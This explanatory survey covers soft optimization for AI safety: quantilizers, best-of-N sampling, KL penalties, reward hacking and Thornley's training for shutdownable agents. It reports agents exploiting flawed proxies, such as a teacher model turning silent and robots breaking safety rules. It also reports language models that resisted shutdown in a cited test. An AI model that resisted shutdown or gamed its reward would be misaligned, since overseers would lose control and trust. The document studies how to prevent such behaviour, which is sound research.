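Many real problems lie between these extremes, because each action affects later choices but the harm still depends on the situation the agent ends up in. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, extended quantilization to Markov decision processes by assigning an unknown, non-negative penalty to each state. A reference policy replaces the base distribution, and its average penalty is at most 1. Kosoy then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result when an adversary sets the penalties.

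That policy maximizes

expected reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states s)

Here Z(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later time counting less, and Z₀(s) is the same share under the reference policy. The number η sets the weight of the penalty relative to reward. The second term penalizes the agent for the state it visits most disproportionately relative to the reference policy, and it rules out any state that the reference policy never visits.

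This penalty accounts for the three-move harm if each state records the moves made so far. The operators reach the state after the third harmful move once in a million attempts. A policy that reaches it once in a thousand attempts has a ratio of 1,000, so its penalty is 1,000η even though each of its moves looked acceptable. If the state does not record the earlier moves, the penalty cannot depend on them and the guarantee does not cover the harm. In the share-trading example, the state would have to include the other computer's record.

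The method also assumes that penalties add up over time, with the same discount as rewards. The designers must know the probabilities of moving between states and how often the reference policy visits each state. The best policy can then depend only on the present state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, but it generally has to be random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an algorithm that finds this policy exactly by linear programming, a standard way to maximize a quantity under constraints. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

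An agent that has to learn its environment does not have this information. Kosoy suggested that the same principle might help such an agent avoid traps if its designers know that the reference policy seldom falls into them.

### What the designers must assume about hidden rewards

The bound on harm requires that the part of the true reward missing from the proxy is never positive. Carey drops that condition and models the true reward of an action as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The designers know only that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the human demonstrations. The strategy with the best guaranteed result depends on what else they can assume.

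- If the hidden reward has an upper limit but may be extremely negative, quantilization gives the best guarantee. The tank fits this description, since a setting may do far more damage than its pumping rate suggests but cannot do much more good.
- If the hidden reward has a lower limit but may be extremely positive, the best choice is either to maximize the proxy or to imitate the demonstrators, depending on the numbers. A quantilizer between the two guarantees less than the better of them.
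- If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation guarantees anything.

The last result occurs because large hidden gains and losses may cancel out in the demonstrations. Suppose operators choose equally often between two actions, one with a hidden reward of +1,000 and the other with −1,000, so their average is zero. If the second action scores slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes it and loses 1,000 at each decision. This doubles the operators' losses, which the bound allows, and gives up all their gains. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

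How often this happens in practice is unclear. Large hidden gains seem unlikely for a controller with a narrow job. But if an agent manages a company or writes public policy, its ordinary decisions may well have large distant effects, both good and bad, so a quantilizer would not be guaranteed to do even as well as the people it imitates.

### Random choice among possibly false rewards

A quantilizer can also work without human demonstrations. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* picks at random among states with rewards above a threshold δ, which makes it a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over states. Everitt and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that at most a share f of the states have false rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that good states are plentiful, meaning that for any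 δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

At least a share 1 − δ of the states then clears the threshold, so the agent's chance of picking a false one is at most f/(1 − δ). If it picks a true one, it gets at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

which is highest when δ = 1 − √f. If one state in a thousand is false, the best threshold is about 0.97. The agent then has at most about a 3% chance of settling in a false state, and its average loss is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward may lose almost everything.

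Random choice helps here because a maximizer seeks out the highest observed reward, which leads it to any false state where a faulty sensor reports the maximum. If false rewards fell on states by chance, choosing at random would achieve nothing. Everitt and colleagues compare random choice to shuffling a sorting algorithm's input first, so that no particular input can reliably slow it down.

The benefit depends on what the agent randomizes over. In another example, one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and all the others lead to a false state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. An epsilon-greedy agent prefers the false state, and most of its random actions lead there too. A quantilizer that chooses at random between the two states picks each half the time. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies would not help if most of them got their reward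 from the same false state.

They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest gave 0.1. After a million steps, an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.03 or less, regardless of the number of goals. With four goals, the quantilizers' average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77, close to the 0.72 expected from picking evenly at random among the five tiles that appeared to give high rewards.

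With one goal, the result fell from 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 to 0.05 at a threshold of 0.8. The same two tiles clear both thresholds, so an even draw would give 0.45 at either one. The quantilizer's definition therefore does not explain the drop, and the one-goal results are weaker evidence for the theory.

The four-goal average also combines very different runs. Each agent draws once and then stays where it is, so about one in five should end up on the false tile permanently. On this grid, those agents lose some points. If the false tile stood for a catastrophe, a one-in-five risk would be unacceptable, and adding good tiles would be the only way to reduce it.

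### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the designer wants | What the proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
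| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy reward, kept a top fraction ranging from 50% to 1%, and trained a neural network to imitate those demonstrations. He compared the quantilizers with a network trained to imitate all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

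The quantilizers beat the proxy maximizer on true reward in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while those with larger q were about as good as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximizer but not generally of imitation.

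The results also do not follow the theory. Only Video Pinball satisfies the condition for a guarantee, because its hidden reward is a penalty and so never positive. Yet quantilizers did best in Hopper, where no guarantee applies. Carey says errors may arise because the networks learn from a sample of human play instead of the full base distribution, and because they imitate that sample imperfectly. A shortage of data may have made these errors worse, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and only four in Video Pinball.

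These experiments show that a quantilizer can avoid the worst results of a bad proxy. Imitation avoided them too, so the experiments do not show that a quantilizer is worth using instead. They also show little about irreversible harm, because the agent started over after every failed run.

### Objections and replies

Critics ask where a safe base distribution would come from. The designers could use years of operating records for the tank, but no such records exist for a task that nobody has done before. A model trained to predict people might not help either. If it puts nearly all the probability on one action, the quantilizer has almost no alternatives to choose from.

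In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn answers that the natural source is a generative model, one trained to produce realistic samples, which the designers steer towards the kind of output they want. But he concludes that quantilizing such a model adds little safety. The quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and it needs much more computation.

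Lowering q makes a quantilizer more likely to succeed, but it also raises the limit on how likely a catastrophe can be. Suppose people succeed at a task once in 1,000 attempts and cause a catastrophe once in a million. For a quantilizer to succeed nearly every time, q can be at most 0.001. A catastrophe may then be up to 1,000 times as likely, or one in 1,000. If people succeed only once in a million attempts, the limit on the probability of catastrophe rises to 1, so it gives no protection. A quantilizer is therefore useful for tasks at which people already succeed fairly often and very rarely cause a catastrophe. This excludes work far beyond human ability.

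The base distribution may also contain catastrophes. Operators occasionally destroy equipment, and the quantilizer may multiply the frequency by 1/q. In the worst case, only harmful actions get a high proxy score, so the whole top fraction is harmful. The designers can raise q, or they can remove known dangers from D before the agent draws from it, which would reduce the risk to zero if they knew which setting was fatal.

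A quantilizer could also skip the very top of the ranking, where a flawed proxy is most likely to mislead. Alex Altair asked in 2023 why quantilizers don't do this, in a question listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. By the optimality theorem, skipping the top weakens the guarantee if the designers know nothing about where the harm lies. An agent that skips the top 1% and draws from the next 9% makes some actions about 11 times as likely, instead of 10, and gets a lower proxy score. But designers who suspect the top of the ranking do know something about the harm, so this result doesn't apply to them. If the proxy ranks the tank's fatal setting first, skipping the top 1% removes it.

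A quantilizer could also fail by handing its task to a maximizer, such as a program it writes to pursue the proxy reward without limits. A satisficer might well do this, since maximizing is an effective way to score well enough. MIRI replies that such delegation can be made very unlikely under the base distribution. If operators would launch an unrestricted maximizer once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100 million. This protection fails if operators routinely use powerful optimizers, because delegation is then an ordinary action.

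A more fundamental criticism is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer whose output is limited to a few bits. A superintelligent agent that can send only one n-bit message can choose among 2ⁿ options. If those options are random samples of human behaviour, it can find one that ranks in about the top 1/2ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ performs about as well. A quantilizer therefore corresponds roughly to a search limited to log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. Researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so some critics conclude that quantilizers offer nothing new.

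The comparison is sound up to a constant number of bits, but it depends on what the bits select from. Using two bits to choose among four samples of ordinary human behaviour is much less dangerous than using them to choose among four programs by an unknown author. A quantilizer's safety comes from the base distribution, and the limit on bits keeps the agent close to it. The internal workings may also differ. A restricted superintelligence might look for a way around its restriction, whereas a program that draws samples and discards the low-scoring ones does no planning of its own.

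Counting bits also makes it easier to see how a tight limit on each decision can leave the agent a lot of freedom over many decisions. Three decisions at q = 0.1 give the agent about 10 bits, which corresponds to the factor of 1,000 calculated above. The tank controller's 10,000 decisions a year give it about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes, which is enough for a small program.

The last difficulty is that operators will always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more, according to a comment on Jeremy Gillen's 2023 post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*. Each step brings a visible gain and only a small increase in danger, so nobody may notice the threshold until after the agent has crossed it. In the five-group example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score from 86 to 100, which everyone at the plant can see. If the fatal setting is in the top group,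 the change also raises the risk of a burst from 9.5% to 63% a year, but the tank looks the same at either value of q until it bursts.

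## Random choice among top candidates in language and robot models

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to improve the output of a language model or robot controller without retraining it. The model draws N outputs at random, a scoring program rates them, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. For language models, the scoring program is often a reward model, a neural network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. Its score is a proxy reward, so a high N brings the same risk of over-optimization as a low q in a quantilizer.

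### Best-of-N sampling and its cap

Best-of-N can return an output only if it appears among the N draws. If the model produces the output with probability p on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most Np. Best-of-N therefore makes no output more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw, whatever the scores are, so N corresponds to 1/q.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact probability. If no two outputs have the same score, the system returns output y with probability

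F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores lower.

If the tank controller draws ten valve settings from the operators' habits and uses the best-scoring one, it picks the fatal setting at most once in 100,000 decisions. That is a risk of at most 9.5% a year, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In the five-group example it averages about 84 points, against the quantilizer's 86, because sometimes all ten draws are mediocre. That fits Taylor's proof that no policy with the same cap scores higher than a quantilizer. However, best-of-N is easier to run because it doesn't require working out where the top tenth begins.

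*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-N, which also draws N outputs but chooses among them at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 all N are equally likely, which is the same as drawing once from the model. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 0.1 and three candidates that score 80, 90 and 100, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. An output can still become at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, because it must appear among the N draws to be chosen.

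### The KL penalty and rare disasters

Developers also train models to score well, which changes the model itself. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard method. The designers fit a reward model to human comparisons of pairs of answers, then adjust the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

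The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution π has moved from the original π₀. It is the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each output it can choose about ten times as likely as under π₀, so its divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare disaster becomes much more likely. Suppose the original model causes a disaster once in a million outputs, and a new policy causes it 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The disaster is now 100,000 times as likely, and the logarithm of 100,000 is 11.5. Because the disaster occurs in only a tenth of the new policy's outputs, it adds 1.15 nats. The other outputs are slightly less likely than before, which subtracts 0.09, for a total of about 1.06 nats.

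A quantilizer with the same divergence, 1.06 nats, has 1/q = e^1.06, or about 2.9, so the disaster happens at most 2.9 times in a million. Best-of-7 has a divergence of at most 1.09 nats, and with it the disaster happens at most seven times in a million. If the tank controller had a KL budget of 1.06 nats at each decision, the tank might last ten decisions on average. With the matching quantilizer, the risk of a burst would be at most 2.8% a year.

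A penalty differs slightly from a budget because it caps how much more likely an output can become only if the range of rewards is limited. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. An output that starts at one in a million reaches 10% if its reward exceeds that of everything else by 11.6β. If rewards can vary by at most 2.3β, no output becomes more than ten times as likely. But developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, in which case no such cap is fixed in advance.

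*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the best policy under a KL penalty still gives bad outputs some probability if the original model did. Once training has reached that policy, making bad outputs rarer lowers the penalized return.

Soft best-of-N approximates the same multiplied distribution, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary best-of-N also comes close to the best policy for a given KL budget. However, the proof concerns typical outputs, and the paper only conjectures that the match extends to atypical ones such as disasters, so the result is little help in judging their risk.

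### The case against relying on KL penalties

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that how well a limit on divergence from the original model works depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. They call errors heavy-tailed if very large ones become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, suppose one output in a million has a score that is 1,000 points too high. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average score and produces a divergence of 0.08 nats. If one output in a trillion is a million points too high, raising its probability to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 10 points with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If the tail continues in this way, a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence, and with no more real value than the original model had.

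If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the result reverses. The true value of the best policy then grows without limit as the designers relax the penalty, provided that true value has no upper limit.

A hard threshold has the same problem. Kwa and his co-authors also study an agent that picks at random among outputs above a score threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a much lighter tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of the original model, because nearly all the outputs above a very high threshold owe their scores to error. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds at any fixed q, but the gain that was supposed to justify the risk disappears.

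In partial reply, the same paper reports that the scores two open reward models gave to random text and to text from a chat model looked mostly light-tailed. A search for extreme scores also found little to exploit. Choosing the highest-scoring text from that search 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. The favourable theorem also requires independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are not independent, since earlier experiments found over-optimization even though reward models look light-tailed. Bounded rewards also prevent the failure, but a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to limit losses beyond the bound.

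Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), two of whom also proved the destruction theorem for asymptotically optimal agents, raise a second objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, this one about the base distribution. In practice the base is a model trained to imitate people, and a good imitator has to allow for many actions a person might take in an unfamiliar situation.

1. In a new situation the imitator cannot rule out many actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability.
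2. An agent that maximizes reward can find those actions and make them common.
3. Simple behaviour is especially hard for the imitator to rule out, and strategies that get nearly the highest possible reward can be simple to describe.
4. Such a strategy therefore costs little divergence from the imitator, even if its divergence from the people is infinite.

They prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. After any simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the highest achievable reward while incurring a penalty that depends on how complicated the event and the reward are to describe. The penalty does not depend directly on how much human behaviour the imitator has seen. More data only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and does so extremely slowly.

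The experiment used the language model Mixtral as both the base model and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and got a higher reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), the agent used much of the budget early to switch to silence. The student then fell silent too, and staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. A second language model, asked which teacher was better, chose the base model over the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 85%.

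Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The agent had exploited a flaw in the imitation. The researchers also found that longer conversations did not weaken the effect, so they advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

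A quantilizer or best-of-N sampler inherits this flaw, because it caps an action's probability at a multiple of what the base model assigns, not of how often people actually take that action. Suppose the tank's operators would never use the fatal setting, but a model trained on their records gives it 1 chance in 10,000. With q = 0.1, the controller may then choose it once in 1,000 decisions, and the tank is almost certain to burst within a year.

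The theory is limited because nobody can build its idealized imitator, and the silent teacher in the experiment was a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Silence was also a simple strategy, so the experiment did not test whether high-reward strategies are generally simple. KL divergence is still better than some alternatives. A 10% limit on total variation distance, which is roughly the share of probability that moves, would let an agent take an action with 10% probability even if the base would never take it. A KL limit forbids such an action entirely.

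The proposed fix is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the humans would give it. If one such model assigns zero probability to the operators using a setting, the agent never uses it. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. No practical version exists yet.

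### When more selection starts to hurt

Best-of-N picks the output with the highest score, and that score is usually too high, just as the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Auction theorists call this problem the winner's curse.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the amount of selection beyond which true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. They prove that average true reward changes direction at most once as the number of candidates, N, grows. If it rises and then falls, the peak is easy to locate as long as designers can measure true reward on a sample of outputs. For soft best-of-N, the peak comes where, among the outputs the system returns, those with higher proxy scores no longer have higher true reward on average.

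One experiment used 60,000 generated answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was correct except at the top of its range, where higher scores meant worse answers. When this fault affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50 onward. At N = 50, there is a 92% chance that at least one draw lands in the faulty 5%, and ordinary best-of-N then always picks an answer from that group.

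They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgement. In the runs where over-optimization appeared, tuning either N or λ avoided the decline. Where selecting by the small model's scores always made results worse, the best choice was no selection at all. The tuning requires some access to the true reward, which designers often lack. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that over-optimization can make best-of-N fail when N is large, and they propose a more cautious sampling rule whose performance does not fall as N grows.

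A developer can optimize against a flawed score by selecting among candidates, retraining the model's weights, or rewriting its standing instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these three methods in a small example that can be computed exactly.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
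| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base model averages a true reward of 0.3085. Under proxy A, which overrates the two rarest outputs, best-of-N raises the average to a peak of about 0.680 at N = 8. The average then falls below the base model's at around N = 87 and approaches 0.100 as the system settles on output e. Optimizing the whole distribution under a KL penalty, which stands in for retraining, peaks at about 0.666 and falls to 0.398 at the weakest penalty tested. The stand-in for prompts, which can shift the probabilities in only one direction and by a limited amount, ends at 0.603.

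A quantilizer with q = 1/8, the same cap as best-of-8, would average 0.73 on these numbers, and one with q = 0.2 would average 0.79. One with q = 0.005 would always choose e and get 0.100. A quantilizer can therefore over-optimize as badly as best-of-N if q is too small.

Proxy B scores output a too highly, and the base model already produces that output half the time. Best-of-2 is enough to cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18, and with the limited prompt method it ends at 0.042. A cap of N on how many times more common an output can become does not prevent this, because output a only has to become twice as common to be the only output.

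Wahi concludes that methods cannot be ranked by danger using their distance from the base. In a second example, a policy 0.280 nats away has an average scoring error of at most 0.33 because it moves away from the error, while a policy 0.013 nats away moves towards the error and reaches 0.40. Small changes to a prompt can be just as misleading. In a production system, one edit that copied vocabulary favoured by an automated judge raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

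### A robot that chooses among 75 plans

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of these ideas on physical tasks, a simulation study reported in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, to control a robot arm. They ran 60 task cases ten times each per setting, with tasks such as putting an apple on a plate without touching an obstacle or a human hand.

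At each decision, the model proposed N short movement plans. A verifier simulated the next five control steps of each plan and scored them, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot carried out five steps of the best-scoring plan and then planned again, for up to 200 steps. The researchers gave the verifier one of three faults: random errors in object positions, typically 10 centimetres along each axis; a simulated arm that responded too weakly; or one that responded too strongly. The faults directly affected only the verifier's scores.

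Without selection (N = 1), the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. The table shows the results at N = 75. The λ values are scaled to the typical spread of scores under each fault, and each soft row shows the λ the study highlights for that fault.

| Verifier | Choice among 75 plans | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Best score | 49.8% | 4.5% |
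| Position errors | Best score | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Position errors | Soft, λ = 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | Best score | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too weak | Soft, λ = 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | Best score | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Arm too strong | Soft, λ = 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the three faults, best-of-75 with a faulty verifier still helped a little, giving 47.0% safe completion and 9.1% violations. But it reduced violations by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.8 for a faultless verifier.

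Some tasks went much worse. In a banana-placement task with the arm modelled as too weak, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. In a soda-can handover with position errors, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. The researchers picked these tasks after seeing the results, and each figure comes from only ten episodes, so they show that such declines can happen but not how common they are.

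A safety filter would not have solved the problem, because the verifier judged some rule-breaking actions safe. The researchers counted these actions in the decision records for the 40 easier cases. As the pool of candidates grew from N = 5 to N = 75, the count rose from 95 to 161 under position errors, from 17 to 50 with the arm modelled as too weak, and from 16 to 42 with it modelled as too strong. A larger pool contains more plans that the verifier wrongly rates as safe, and no rule based on the same verifier can remove them.

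Moderately soft selection helped under both arm faults. It beat the unsteered robot by eight or nine points, which is well beyond chance. It also beat hard selection by about four points, but with 600 episodes per setting, a difference of that size could be luck. With λ = 0.5, most of the gain over the unsteered robot disappeared because the system ignored useful scores along with the misleading ones.

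Khattar and colleagues also fitted new weights for safety and progress. In one group of tasks near simulated people, the new weights raised safe completions at N = 75 to 43 of 50 episodes, from 34 with soft selection and the original weights. But across all the test cases with the arm modelled as too weak, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8%. Under position errors, the fitting procedure set the safety weight to zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%. The simulator reset after every episode, so none of these violations did lasting harm.

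### What the randomness itself contributes

Choosing at random among the 75 plans, regardless of score, gives the same behaviour as the unsteered robot, so randomness in the final choice has no benefit by itself. When the arm was modelled as too weak, picking the plan with the best score added 4.9 points of safe completion, and softening the choice added another 4.3. Softening also moves the system back towards the base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the second gain came from the added randomness or from that shift.

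Khalaf's results suggest that it is mainly the second. Lowering N avoids the decline as well as lowering λ does, even though ordinary best-of-N doesn't choose randomly among the candidates it has drawn. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) compare the methods more directly in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. They combined the scores of four language models on school mathematics problems, with weights fitted to 200 worked examples. With the scores well calibrated, picking the top-scoring candidate was more accurate than a soft random choice, by an average of 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points, whichever of the four models generated the candidates.

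Randomness matters more in the first step, when the model draws its candidates, because the cap depends on that draw being random, as it does for a quantilizer. But the cap is only useful if disasters are already rare in the base distribution.

In the tank example, suppose the fatal setting scores 100 and the other nine candidates score 80. When the fatal setting is among the candidates, ordinary best-of-10 always picks it, while soft best-of-10 with λ = 0.1 picks it 45% of the time. Soft sampling therefore lowers the yearly risk from 9.5% to about 4.4%. Ordinary best-of-10 would have a yearly risk of only 0.1% if the operators chose that setting once in 100 million decisions instead of once in a million.

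## Agents trained to choose at random how long they run

A quantilizer or best-of-N sampler uses chance to limit how far an agent pushes its score. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes using chance to stop an agent from keeping itself running. Designers would train the agent to choose at random between short and long runs, so that it has no reason to resist being switched off.

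### Why a reward maximizer may avoid shutdown

An agent gains nothing after shutdown, so a maximizer will delay shutdown whenever it expects to gain more from the extra running time than it loses by delaying. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of running for a second step, in which it makes two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but raises the chance of a second step to 90%. A maximizer therefore resists, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2.

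*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) shows that this applies to many other goals. Suppose a reward function makes shutting down the best choice in some new situation. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to gives a new reward function. Under this one, shutting down is no longer the best choice if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. With 99 such states, each reward function that favours shutdown has 99 counterparts that don't.

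Counting reward functions predicts behaviour only if training is equally likely to produce each reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad adds that agents may have several goals. Money helps with most goals, but few people rob banks, because they also care about other things.

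The experimental evidence is mixed too. Thorstad discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models learned, partway through a list of mathematics problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all since superseded) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining to them how to comply.

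### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's proposal depends on a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. An agent that meets this condition prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but never prefers one trajectory to another of a different length. "Prefer" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when choosing between them, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

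Under Thornley's condition, the agent chooses at random between a short run worth $10 and a long run worth $10, and still does so if the long run is worth $1 million. An agent that was indifferent in the ordinary sense would take the long run once it was worth $11. When both runs are equally long, Thornley's agent always takes $11 over $10. Earlier theorems, which showed that agents often have reasons to cause or prevent shutdown, do not apply to this agent because they depend on the assumption that a small improvement always breaks a tie.

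### The DReST reward

Ordinary training tends to make an agent settle on whichever run length earns more reward. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward function that discourages this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

1. The agent performs the same task many times in a row. It cannot tell which run of the series it is in.
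2. Each run earns a preliminary reward, which is the value of what the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The best short run and the best long run therefore both earn 1.
3. The training program multiplies the preliminary reward by

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as the current one, and k is the number of available lengths. If the agent had used all lengths equally, each would have come up (i − 1)/k times before the current run. The agent earns less than the preliminary reward for a length it has used more often than that, and more for a length it has used less often.

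For example, suppose the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one, λ is 0.9, and the series has two runs. The multiplier is 1 in the first run. In the second, it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats the first length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.95 in total. Switching every time would earn 2.05, but the agent cannot do so reliably because the two runs look identical to it. Its best strategy is to choose either length with equal probability in each run, which earns 2.00 on average, compared with 1.97 for choosing one length 90% of the time. Taking a coin worth 1 in a short run would halve the reward for that run, so the agent also earns more by collecting the most valuable coin at each length.

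The difference grows with the length of the series. Over 64 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 19 in total, and one that tosses a fair coin averages about 67. Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that any policy with the highest expected total splits its choices evenly. That is true for two runs, but for 64 runs with λ = 0.9, the formula gives an average of 67.6 for a 70:30 split and 66.9 for an even split, because the rarer length earns a large bonus whenever it comes up. The gain is only 1%, and the agents they trained ended up close to an even split.

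### Scores in the gridworlds

The agents moved around small grids, collecting coins. In the main example, a run ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. Thornley and colleagues used two measures:

- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90:10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.
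- Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.

In one experiment, ten agents trained with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, all using a simple algorithm that learns a separate choice for each situation. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids not used in training.

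| Test | Reward in training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example grid | Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Main example grid | DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| New grids, PPO | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| New grids, PPO | DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| New grids, A2C | Ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| New grids, A2C | DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The ordinary networks had higher Usefulness than the DReST networks on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the DReST networks from fitting those grids too closely.

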